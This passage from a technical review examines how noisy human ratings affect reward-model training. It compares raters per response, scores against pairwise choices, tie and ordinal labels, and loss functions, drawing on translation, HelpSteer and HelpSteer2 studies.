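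Reidsma and Carletta propose checking disagreements for patterns. If the disagreements are random, they argue, the two coders' labels should be unrelated on the items where they disagree. This check doesn't work for quality scores. Raters with purely random errors will often disagree by giving a bad response a 0 and a 1, or a good one a 3 and a 4, so their scores correlate even among the disagreements. A developer could instead check whether the gap between two raters' scores depends on features such as response length. That would reveal a preference that only one rater has, but not one that both share.

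### Agreement between raters is not a ceiling

When rater errors are random, a reward model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between raters is not the upper limit on model performance that researchers often take it to be. By the formulas above, two raters' scores correlate at $\rho$, but a model that outputs true quality correlates with each rater's scores at $\sqrt\rho$, which is higher. With a reliability of 0.465, two raters order random pairs the same way 65% of the time, while a perfect reward model would match either rater 74% of the time and the true order every time.

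If the raters are at this level, a reward model that matches their held-out judgements on 70% of pairs is close to the 74% limit, although 70% looks mediocre. But a bias that the raters share can inflate the model's measured accuracy, as the overused label did in the simulation.

### More responses or more raters per response

A developer who can pay for 30,000 scores could buy one score for each of 30,000 responses or three for each of 10,000. Take again the task of estimating how much a feature such as a false claim changes the score. Let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance in quality that the feature does not explain, $k$ the number of raters per response and $K$ the total number of scores. An average over the $K/k$ responses has the variance

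$$\frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}{K/k} = \frac{k\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

On a fixed budget, each additional rater per response increases the variance, because having fewer responses to learn from outweighs the smaller error in each response's score. If $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are equal, using three raters per response instead of one doubles the variance.

The result changes if new responses are expensive. If obtaining one costs as much as $c$ scores, the best number of raters per response is $\sqrt{c}\,\sigma_e/\sigma_u$, which is two when $c = 1$ and the error variance is four times the unexplained variance in quality. The value of $c$ is small when language models generate the responses, since this costs almost nothing, and larger when people write the prompts by hand.

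Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for test data. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for noisy labels and wants to pick the more accurate of two binary classifiers. If the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking correctly. They conjecture that the same holds for budgets of any size, and have checked this numerically for more than four billion settings.

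Part of their reasoning can be worked out by hand. If each label is right with probability $q$, a majority vote of three is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The vote increases the expected gap between the two classifiers' measured accuracies by a factor of $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1.5. With $q = 0.74$, the vote is right 83% of the time and the factor is 1.38. Labelling three times as many items is equivalent to increasing the gap by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73.

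Dorner and Hardt assume that every item's label is more likely to be right than wrong, where the right label is the one a majority of all possible raters would choose. One label per item may not be best if the label errors favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels in a way that happens to favour the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive. The first exception could matter for reward models. If raters prefer longer responses and one of two reward models also gives longer responses higher scores, the labels favour that model even if it is worse.

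The theorem is about comparing finished models, not training them. Dorner and Hardt review earlier work on training and report mixed results. Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that some decision-tree learners did better with many labels per item when the labels were very noisy. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in 2021 for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise, which is closer to training a reward model. Lin and colleagues found that the answer depended on the subject and the learning algorithm's settings.

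*Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added controlled amounts of label noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more important it became to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones. A classifier trained on categories isn't computing an average, so this result need not contradict the variance formula. A vote among repeated labels can replace a wrong category with the right one, and a network trained on too many wrong categories may start to fit them.

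Researchers also disagree about whether to combine several labels for the same item or train on each one. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares these approaches on a set of images with simulated labellers, mostly using a majority vote as the way of combining labels, and leaves open whether a more sophisticated method could do as well as keeping every label. For scores and squared error the question hardly matters, because

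$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r - s_j)^2 = k(r-\bar{s})^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}(s_j-\bar{s})^2$$

The last term does not depend on the reward model, so training on three separate scores pushes the model in the same direction as training on their average, with three times the weight.

A developer who collects only one score per response cannot estimate reliability, compare how severely raters score the same responses, or notice a careless rater, even if single scores are the most efficient way to train. A sensible compromise is to collect one score for most responses and several for a random sample.

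### Simulated ratings of translations

Machine translation researchers tested how well models learn from noisy scores before reward models for chatbots existed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) used an automatic measure called BLEU as the true rating. BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. The researchers made these ratings coarser, noisier or more skewed, then used them to improve translation models by reinforcement learning. The translation model learned from each rating directly, without a separate reward model.

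With perfect ratings, one pass over about 167,000 German sentences raised the average BLEU of the translations by 2.82 points, and a similar pass over Chinese sentences raised it by 1.08. The three kinds of distortion had different effects:

| Distortion | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|
| Rounding to six or more levels | None |
| Rounding to fewer levels | Smaller with each level removed, but still positive with two |
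| Random error with a fifth of the variance of human raters | None |
| Random error with the full variance of human raters | About 30% smaller |
| Most degrees of harshness or generosity | At most 10% smaller |
| Extreme harshness | Up to 35% smaller |

The human variance came from Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of 7,200 translations. A translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. Errors of that size removed less than a third of the improvement, which supports the view that noisy scores remain useful. The result on rounding also agrees with the earlier finding that more than about five points add little. Most sentences had low BLEU scores, so many of the upper levels were nearly empty, and the models in effect learned from fewer levels than the scale had.

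Nguyen and colleagues simulated only errors that training can average out. The random errors were independent and centred on the true rating. The harsh and generous raters followed a fixed curve that never changed the order of two translations. Extreme harshness did damage mainly by pushing the ratings of mediocre translations so close to zero that they barely differed. None of the simulated raters favoured a particular kind of bad translation.

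### Star ratings from shoppers

Real ratings did much worse. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied 148,000 star ratings from eBay users. Visitors to a product page could see the original English title next to its Spanish translation and rate the translation from one to five stars. eBay did not tell them what the stars meant. Half of the 69,412 titles had an average rating of five stars.

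Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their average ratings correlated at −0.05 with the users' averages. The experts also agreed poorly with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12). Errors in their averages would weaken any correlation, but a moderate one should still have been visible across 1,000 titles. Three other annotators looked at 2,000 user ratings and agreed with 42.3% of them, tending to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. Users gave one translated title, for a packet of bean seeds, an average rating of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66.

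Training on the star ratings did not improve the translation model, whose BLEU score was 28.38 before training and 28.19 after. Training on the same ratings assigned to translations at random also gave 28.19. Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on the star ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with held-out ratings, whereas the same kind of model trained on automatic scores reached 0.88. Training the translation model with the star-rating reward model raised the predicted user rating but not BLEU, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

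Training only on the translations with five stars raised BLEU to 34.35, about as much as training on a random selection of the same size (34.16) or on all the translations (34.47). The gain came from exposing the translation model to product titles, which were missing from its original training data, and not from the stars.

The third premise's conclusion is right here, but low agreement may not be the reason. A shopper might give one star because the product was disappointing, the photo was poor or the delivery was late. Kreutzer and colleagues mention several such influences and could not rule them out. If these influences caused most of the low ratings, the ratings measured something other than translation quality, and ten times as many shoppers would not have helped. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the eBay ratings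 as a case where real-world noise was high enough to prevent learning completely, but "noise" is a misleading term if the shoppers were accurately reporting their opinion of the product.

The eBay researchers had more success using shoppers' behaviour. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the title higher the more of its words appeared in the query. Training on this signal raised BLEU to 34.52, about the same as training on the translations alone. It also raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for training without the signal.

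### Scores from 16 students

The eBay result led to a more careful experiment. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen scored 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the two translations in each of 400 pairs. The first group saw 200 of the translations twice, and the second saw 100 of the pairs twice.

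Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for choices. Standardising each rater's scores raised the alpha for scores to 0.28, but no comparable correction was available for choices. Students agreed with themselves more than with each other. Their average alpha on repeated items was 0.40 for scores and 0.51 for choices, though the difference between these two figures was not statistically significant. Keeping only the eight students who scored most consistently raised the alpha between raters to 0.51 for scores. Keeping only the five who chose most consistently raised it to 0.39 for choices.

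Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on the averaged scores and on the choices, and used each to improve a translation model that started with a BLEU score of 27.0. For comparison, they trained reward models on automatic scores for the same translations, which they considered nearly free of noise. They tested each reward model by how strongly its rewards were associated with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference:

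| Training data for the reward model | Strength of association | BLEU afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Students' scores | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Scores from the eight most consistent students | 0.23 | 28.1 |
| Automatic scores | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Students' choices | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Choices computed from automatic scores | 0.13 | 27.8 |

Human scores with an alpha of 0.28 worked almost as well as clean ones, and removing inconsistent raters made almost no difference to the translations. This is evidence against the third premise, but it is weakened by the fact that the reward model was trained on averaged scores. If all 16 students scored every translation, as the design suggests, the Spearman-Brown formula gives those averages a reliability of about 0.86, even though the individual scores were mostly error.

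To stop the reward models from memorising the small set of human scores, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 automatically scored translations from other subjects, which supplied about four fifths of the training batches. Some of the improvement may be due to this extra data rather than to the students. Training a reward model on the extra data alone would have shown how much.

Rater error doesn't explain why the choices did worse than the scores, since choices computed from automatic scores did no better than the students' choices. The test favoured regression because it ranked translations of different sentences against each other, and a Bradley-Terry loss leaves differences between sentences undetermined. There were also only 400 pairs, compared with 800 scored translations. The small gap in BLEU is harder to dismiss, because the reward models were meant to improve translation.

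### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2

These experiments used small translation models that predate large language models. In a comparison closer to current practice, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models from the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The datasets included HelpSteer, which has one rater per response, and HelpSteer2, which has at least three. Random guessing would score 50% in each RewardBench category.

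| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |

The overall figure is the average of the first four categories, and it rises by 22.7 points from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues separately report Prior Sets, which consists of test data from older preference datasets. They attribute HelpSteer2's performance partly to the quality of the data. They used several raters per response because early explorations suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training.

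However, NVIDIA changed much more than the number of raters:

- **Prompts.** HelpSteer has single questions averaging about 2,500 characters, many of them business tasks with a long reference text. HelpSteer2's prompts average about 700 characters, come mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, and include exchanges of several turns.
- **Responses.** One 43-billion-parameter model wrote all of HelpSteer's responses. Several generations of NVIDIA's models, another company's model and human writers produced HelpSteer2's, which are three times as long and vary more in helpfulness.
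- **Scoring.** Raters scored HelpSteer's responses independently of each other, but they scored HelpSteer2's two responses to a prompt one after the other.
- **Filtering.** NVIDIA and its vendor filtered HelpSteer2 by how closely its raters agreed, which is impossible with one rater per response.

The pattern across categories also suggests that rater error was not the main cause. If HelpSteer's scores had been too noisy to learn from, the reward model should have done badly everywhere. Instead it did slightly better than the HelpSteer2 model on Chat and Prior Sets, and failed on Safety and Reasoning. HelpSteer's prompts, which Wang and colleagues chose partly to fill gaps in Open Assistant, cover tasks such as summarising, rewriting, brainstorming and answering questions, but have no category for harmful requests or reasoning. A model trained on them would probably struggle with safety and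 reasoning even if every score were perfect.

A rough calculation also suggests that random error alone would not make HelpSteer less informative than HelpSteer2. HelpSteer has 37,120 responses with single scores, and HelpSteer2 has 21,362 with averages of three scores. If raters in both projects had a reliability of 0.465, their errors were random and the responses varied equally in quality, then by the variance formula above, HelpSteer's scores would be slightly more informative.

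The Open Assistant result is more relevant to untrained raters. Volunteers scored the responses with less preparation than NVIDIA's contractors had, but the dataset still produced a better reward model overall than HelpSteer did, with 89.9% on Reasoning. Open Assistant also has different prompts, more conversations (59,400 compared with 37,100) and rankings as well as scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters. The result does show that a dataset built by volunteers can train a reward model that performs far above chance.

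A cleaner experiment would keep HelpSteer2's prompts and responses and change only the scores. A developer could train one reward model on a single original score per response, chosen at random before any filtering, and another on the final averages. If the two did about equally well on RewardBench, most of the 22.7 points would have to come from the prompts and responses.

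## Scores compared with pairwise choices

Many developers collect pairwise choices because they believe people compare more reliably than they score. The studies described so far give this belief little support. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters agreed about equally well in both formats, and in Kreutzer and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.23 for the students' scores and 0.24 for their choices.

A choice records only the direction of a difference, so scores and choices with similar agreement coefficients can contain different amounts of error. If two raters' score differences correlate at 0.3, the raters prefer the same response about 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.2. Choices that agree as well as scores do may therefore contain less error. Whether that makes them more useful depends on how much information a choice leaves out.

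### How much less error choices need

In *When Is It Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Nihar Shah and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers typically compared items faster than they scored them, and with less error per judgement. But each comparison provides less information than a score, so comparing gave better estimates only when the error in comparisons was low enough.

In a simplified model, one response is better than another by $d$, and $n$ raters judge the pair. If each rater scores both responses, the difference between a rater's two scores is $d$ plus an error with variance $v$, and the average difference across raters has an error variance of $v/n$.

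If the raters choose instead, suppose each follows the sign of $d$ plus a normally distributed error with variance $w$. A share $p = \Phi(d/\sqrt{w})$ of them then picks the better response, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer can work backwards from that share to $d$, with an error variance of roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(d/\sqrt{w})^2}\cdot\frac{w}{n}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For two responses of nearly equal quality this is about $1.57\,w/n$. Choices therefore give the better estimate only if $w$ is below about 64% of $v$, which means a typical error at least 20% smaller.

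Choices do worse when the responses differ more. The factor rises from 1.57 to 2.3 when $d$ equals the typical error, and to 7.6 when $d$ is twice that. At that point 98% of people pick the same response, which gives little information about the size of the difference. This hardly matters to a developer who only needs to know which response is better.

Speed can also affect which format is better. If raters could make two choices in the time it takes to score one pair, choices would give better estimates for close pairs even with the same error. The speed advantage is probably smaller for long responses, because raters have to read both in either format.

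### Raters with incompatible scales

Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah proved in *Your 2 Is My 1, Your 3 Is My 9* (2018) that scores can contain more usable information than their order does, even if nobody knows how the raters' scales differ. This counters a common argument for pairwise choices, which is that only the order of one rater's scores means anything because every rater uses a scale differently.

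Suppose rater A would give the better of two responses a 4 and the worse one a 3, while rater B would give them a 1 and a 0. Each rater scores only one response, assigned at random. Ranking a single response provides no information, so a developer who uses only rankings has to guess which response is better. Picking the response with the higher score does no better in this example, because it is right when A scores the better response (4 against 0) and wrong when A scores the worse one (3 against 1).

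A rule with some randomness beats guessing. On a scale of 0 to 4, the developer picks the first response with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{s_1 - s_2}{8}$$

When A scores the better response, the rule picks it 100% of the time. When B does, the rule picks it 25% of the time. The average is 62.5%. For any two raters, with $f_A(t)$ and $f_B(t)$ as the scores they give to a response of quality $t$, the average chance of picking the better response is

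$$\frac12 + \frac{\bigl[f_A(t_1)-f_A(t_2)\bigr]+\bigl[f_B(t_1)-f_B(t_2)\bigr]}{16}$$

Both brackets are positive if each rater would give the better response a higher score, however oddly they use the scale otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to regression. If developers assign raters at random, a better response has a higher expected score, so a reward model trained on enough raw scores can learn the right order. The sizes of the differences may still be wrong. On a coarse scale, the better response's expected score is no higher if every rater would give both responses the same score. The proof also assumes that raters agree about which response is better and differ only in how they use the scale, so it doesn't cover lasting differences of opinion.

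### When scores and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement for the same responses. People scored single responses by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared pairs of these responses and could call them equal. The researchers turned the scores into choices by subtraction and checked 500 comparisons:

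| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tied scores, but a preference in the choice | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but a tie in the choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

Scores and choices disagreed in 59.4% of cases. Most of these disagreements were a tie in one format and a preference in the other (45% of all cases), while 14.2% of all cases were reversals. When both formats produced a preference, it was for the same response about two thirds of the time. The paper's introduction gives the disagreement rate as 58%, apparently because it swaps the figures for people and GPT-3.5.

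Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement between scores and pairwise choices to people judging different aspects of quality in each format, but their evidence for any particular difference is weak. They write in the abstract that people score denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. In one of their main examples, however, people penalised a response for its density when scoring it and preferred it for its density when comparing it with another.

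Ordinary rater error could explain much of the disagreement. In another part of the study, one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same measure, the scores and choices in the table above matched 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to attribute the disagreement to the format. Neither result is impressive, since randomly pairing the same scores and choices would give about 56%.

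The pattern of ties doesn't clearly favour pairwise choices either. People chose a winner in 67% of the pairs with tied scores, which fits the idea that they notice small differences when they compare. But in 57% of the pairs that people called equal, the scores differed. About 80% of responses also scored above 4, and this crowding at the top of the scale would produce ties however well people judged.

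### Reward models trained on GPT-3.5's judgements

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models, but used judgements by GPT-3.5 because they had only about 6,000 from humans. GPT-3.5 gave 24,600 scores and compared 46,500 pairs. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed. Nearly half the pairs were ties, which they left out of training.

They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to 553 new prompts, and compared the results with responses by an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly picked response:

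| Reward model trained on | Judged by human choices | Judged by human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained in the same format, but the evidence is thin. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point difference in the last column is well within sampling error. The larger difference, 5.9 points, is only about twice its standard error if the two sets of results are independent. The results mildly favour pairwise choices, which cost four times as much ($600 instead of $150). They don't show how errors by untrained people would affect either reward model.

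### The same raters in both formats

HelpSteer2-Preference gives a closer comparison, because the same people judged the same responses in both formats. NVIDIA's raters first scored the two responses to a prompt, then chose between them on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both responses but couldn't call them equal, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers.

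Scores rarely contradicted choices. In the 6,667 published pairs that *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used, the chosen response had the higher helpfulness score in 82%, the same score in 16% and a lower one in 2%. The reversal rate was far higher in Bansal and colleagues' data. Averaging several raters' judgments and filtering out disagreements must have removed many reversals from HelpSteer2-Preference. Its raters also had an obvious reason to choose consistently, since they had just scored both responses.

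Before any filtering, the raters' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.489 for choices, compared with 0.465 for helpfulness scores. The difference is small, and three features of the data make it hard to interpret:

- The scales have different gaps. Two raters who barely disagree about a close pair may choose −1 and 1, which are two points apart because there is no zero. Raters who barely disagree about a score are one point apart.
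- A rater's severity lowers the kappa for scores but cancels in a choice.
- Kappa depends on spread, and differences between responses may be spread out more or less than the quality of single responses.

A fairer test would be to subtract each rater's two helpfulness scores and calculate kappa for the differences. This would measure how well raters agree about the same pairs when they express their preferences through scores.

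After filtering, kappa was 0.878 for choices and 0.791 for helpfulness. The same filters as in HelpSteer2 raised the kappa for choices to 0.843, and the researchers then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average choice rounded to zero. That last step has no equivalent for scores, so the larger gap doesn't show that choices are more reliable.

Raters favoured the second response by a similar margin in both formats. They preferred it in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They gave the second response a higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favoured the response they read last. If raters favoured the later response, asking them to choose didn't remove that bias.

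### Preferences between responses with equal scores

Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This is their best evidence that choices capture finer differences than scores do. However, they counted a preference as consistent if the average of the three choices closest to each other didn't round to zero, and random choices would often pass this test too.

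If raters see no difference between two responses and pick "slightly better" for either one at random, three raters will all pick the same side 25% of the time. When two pick one side and the third picks the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. With five such raters, at least three will always pick the same side, so keeping the three closest ratings always produces a consistent preference.

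If about a fifth of the tied pairs had five raters, as in HelpSteer2 overall, random choices would produce a consistent preference in about 40% of the tied pairs, not far below the observed 45.5%. Many of the raters' preferences may still have been real, but the 45.5% figure is weak evidence of that. A developer could check by asking new raters to compare the tied pairs and seeing how often they prefer the same response as the original raters.

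### Using the strength of a preference

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to train on choices: the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, Llama 2's margin loss and their own scaled loss. They set the margin $m$ to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$:

$$L_{\text{scaled}}(\theta) = -m\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

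The table shows how strongly each loss pushes two rewards further apart (the size of its slope), depending on how far apart they already are:

| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Margin, slightly better | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin, much better | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Scaled, slightly better | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Scaled, much better | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

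The margin loss strongly widens the gap in reward until it exceeds the margin. This treats "much better" as a gap of at least three units of reward, although the label gives no basis for that number. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. It assumes no particular gap, but a mistaken "much better" also counts three times.

All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Their overall scores on RewardBench were:

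| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
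| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on choices differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of roughly half a point for a test with 2,985 tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. They also say that choices computed from scores worked comparatively poorly in early experiments, but they give no figures.

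The researchers take the combined model's RewardBench score of 93.7 as a sign that numeric scores and pairwise choices contain complementary information. This is plausible, but the gain over helpfulness regression is only 0.7 points, and the combined model also had more training. The final 0.4 points came from moving the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage. The researchers tried 28 step sizes, so some of that gain could be luck if they chose the step size by its RewardBench result.

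The two formats had slightly different amounts of data. After filtering, 6,766 pairs (about 13,500 responses) remained for training on choices, while HelpSteer2's training set has scores for about 20,000 responses. More importantly, screened contractors supplied all the judgements, and filtering removed most disagreement before training. The experiment shows that scores and choices work about equally well when the data is clean, but not which format would work better with untrained raters and no filter.

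*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, including scores from 1 to 10 and pairwise choices. The experiments used ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. With error-free feedback, different formats could perform similarly well, and the best one depended on the task. The simulation computed both scores and choices from a known reward, so this result can't show whether people make fewer mistakes in one format.

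### Training on ties and slight preferences

Developers usually discard ties, which wastes judgements they have paid for. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama 3 team discarded weak preferences as well. Its raters could call a response significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and the team kept only the first two labels, which it merged into one.

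Liu and colleagues keep all the labels by giving each a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. A clear preference for the first response is 1, a clear preference for the second is 0, and a tie is 0.5. With $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)$, the loss for a pair is

$$L(\theta) = -Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

When $Z$ is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Training on a tie moves the two rewards closer together. A developer who gets preferences by subtracting scores could use the same loss and label equal scores 0.5 instead of dropping those pairs.

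The method rests on one assumption, that labels are unbiased:

$$E[Z \mid x,y_1,y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The average label for a pair has to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose 80% of people prefer it. Three sets of labels can all average 0.8:

| Available labels | Labels for this pair | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 for 80% of raters, 0 for 20% | 0.16 |
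| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 for 60% of raters, 0.5 for 40% | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 for every rater | 0 |

All three kinds of label lead to the same reward model given enough data, because the expected loss depends only on the average label. Finer labels can reach that model with fewer judgements because they vary less around the average. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels never make the model more prone to fitting random error.

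Real raters may not satisfy the assumption. People who call a response "slightly better" are usually describing the size of the difference, not estimating how many others would agree. Almost everyone could prefer a response with a small improvement, such as one corrected spelling mistake. If 98% of people prefer the corrected version but every rater calls it "slightly better", a label of 0.8 is far too low. The model would still learn the right order, but would make the gap in reward too small. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, which would require raters to predict other people's opinions.

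To test the method, Liu and colleagues took the probabilities from a strong reward model as the truth and sampled labels from them. They then trained two small models on each type of label, five times each. The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
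| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties accounted for most of the improvement, and going from three levels to five added little. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the type of label hardly mattered. The researchers sampled the labels to be unbiased, so the experiment shows what finer labels can do when that assumption holds, but not whether human labels satisfy it.

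A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy was 77.5% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 76.6% and 83.2% without ties. The models did about as well with a quarter as many clear preferences, so the ties were apparently useful. Training on ties alone failed because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same reward.

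Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, set the margin in the reward model's loss according to how much votes on each pair disagreed. They asked a language model to compare each pair ten times. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated public preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with several good answers, but barely changed (0.802 to 0.799) for prompts with one right answer. The test had only 150 pairs and the votes were simulated, so the improvement may not hold up. The method could work with human raters if a developer collected several choices per pair.

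### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts. This matters when a developer uses rewards to keep the best 30% of a dataset with many prompts, but not when the developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much scores help with this task. For the responses to one prompt, they split the regression loss into two parts:

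$$\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-s_i)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i\bigl[(r_i-\bar r)-(s_i-\bar s)\bigr]^2 + (\bar r-\bar s)^2$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between the responses' scores, and the second measures the error in their average. Suppose two responses have scores of 4 and 2, and the model outputs 2 and 0. The difference is right, so the first part is 0, but both rewards are two points too low, which makes the second part 4. The Bradley-Terry loss has no counterpart to the second part.

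The researchers trained small models on HelpSteer prompts with four scored responses each. One group of models learned the correct average for every prompt, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third had no average to learn. Each model then picked the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. Results for the larger models (1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five runs) were:

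| Training target | Average helpfulness of the responses kept | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| No averages | 3.23 | 76.1% |

A random selection would average 2.85, and a selection by the human scores would average 3.81. The models without averages were best at ordering responses to the same prompt but chose worse responses overall. A developer who compared these models with a test like RewardBench, which checks only within-prompt order, could therefore pick one that selects worse responses overall.

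A separate experiment compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on HelpSteer2 pairs. The responses that the regression models selected averaged 3.22 for helpfulness, compared with 3.04 for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 3.07 for Bradley-Terry with a margin based on the difference in helpfulness scores. Random selection would average 2.83, so regression improved on it by almost twice as much as ordinary Bradley-Terry did.

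The tests also used human scores from HelpSteer to measure quality. If raters scored summaries more harshly than brainstorming for no good reason, a model that learned this habit would seem to select better responses. The researchers haven't shown that scores lead to better language models either. They trained models on data selected with and without the prompt averages of existing reward models, and found no difference. The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect one, because neither model was clearly better than the starting model.

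Reward models trained on choices can still learn something about differences between prompts. Three of the six existing reward models in the main tests were trained on choices. Subtracting each prompt's average reward, estimated from separate responses, made all three select worse responses. For one model, the average helpfulness fell from 3.27 to 2.94. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require these averages to be informative, but they may be because one network scores every prompt, so features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise rewards on others.

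### Why HelpSteer2's scores barely differ between prompts

A model can learn about differences between prompts from scores only if raters record those differences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that differences between prompts account for 24% of the variance in helpfulness scores in HelpSteer but only 2% in HelpSteer2, which is indistinguishable from zero. In HelpSteer2, knowing the score of one response barely helps predict the score of the other response to the same prompt.

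HelpSteer2's raters, unlike HelpSteer's, scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so each score may partly reflect a comparison with the other response. If both answers to a hard question are poor, a rater might give the better one a 3 because it looks good next to the other.

A small effect of this kind would be enough. Suppose the real between-prompt share is 0.24, and raters who see both responses subtract a fraction $c$ of the pair's average quality, measured from the overall average. The difference between the two responses stays the same, and the share becomes

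$$\frac{0.62(1-c)^2-0.38}{0.62(1-c)^2+0.38}$$

where 0.62 is the variance of the pair's average and 0.38 is the variance of half the difference, for a total variance of 1. With $c = 0.2$, the share falls to 0.02. Raters would only have to take 0.2 points off both scores when a pair is a full point better than usual.

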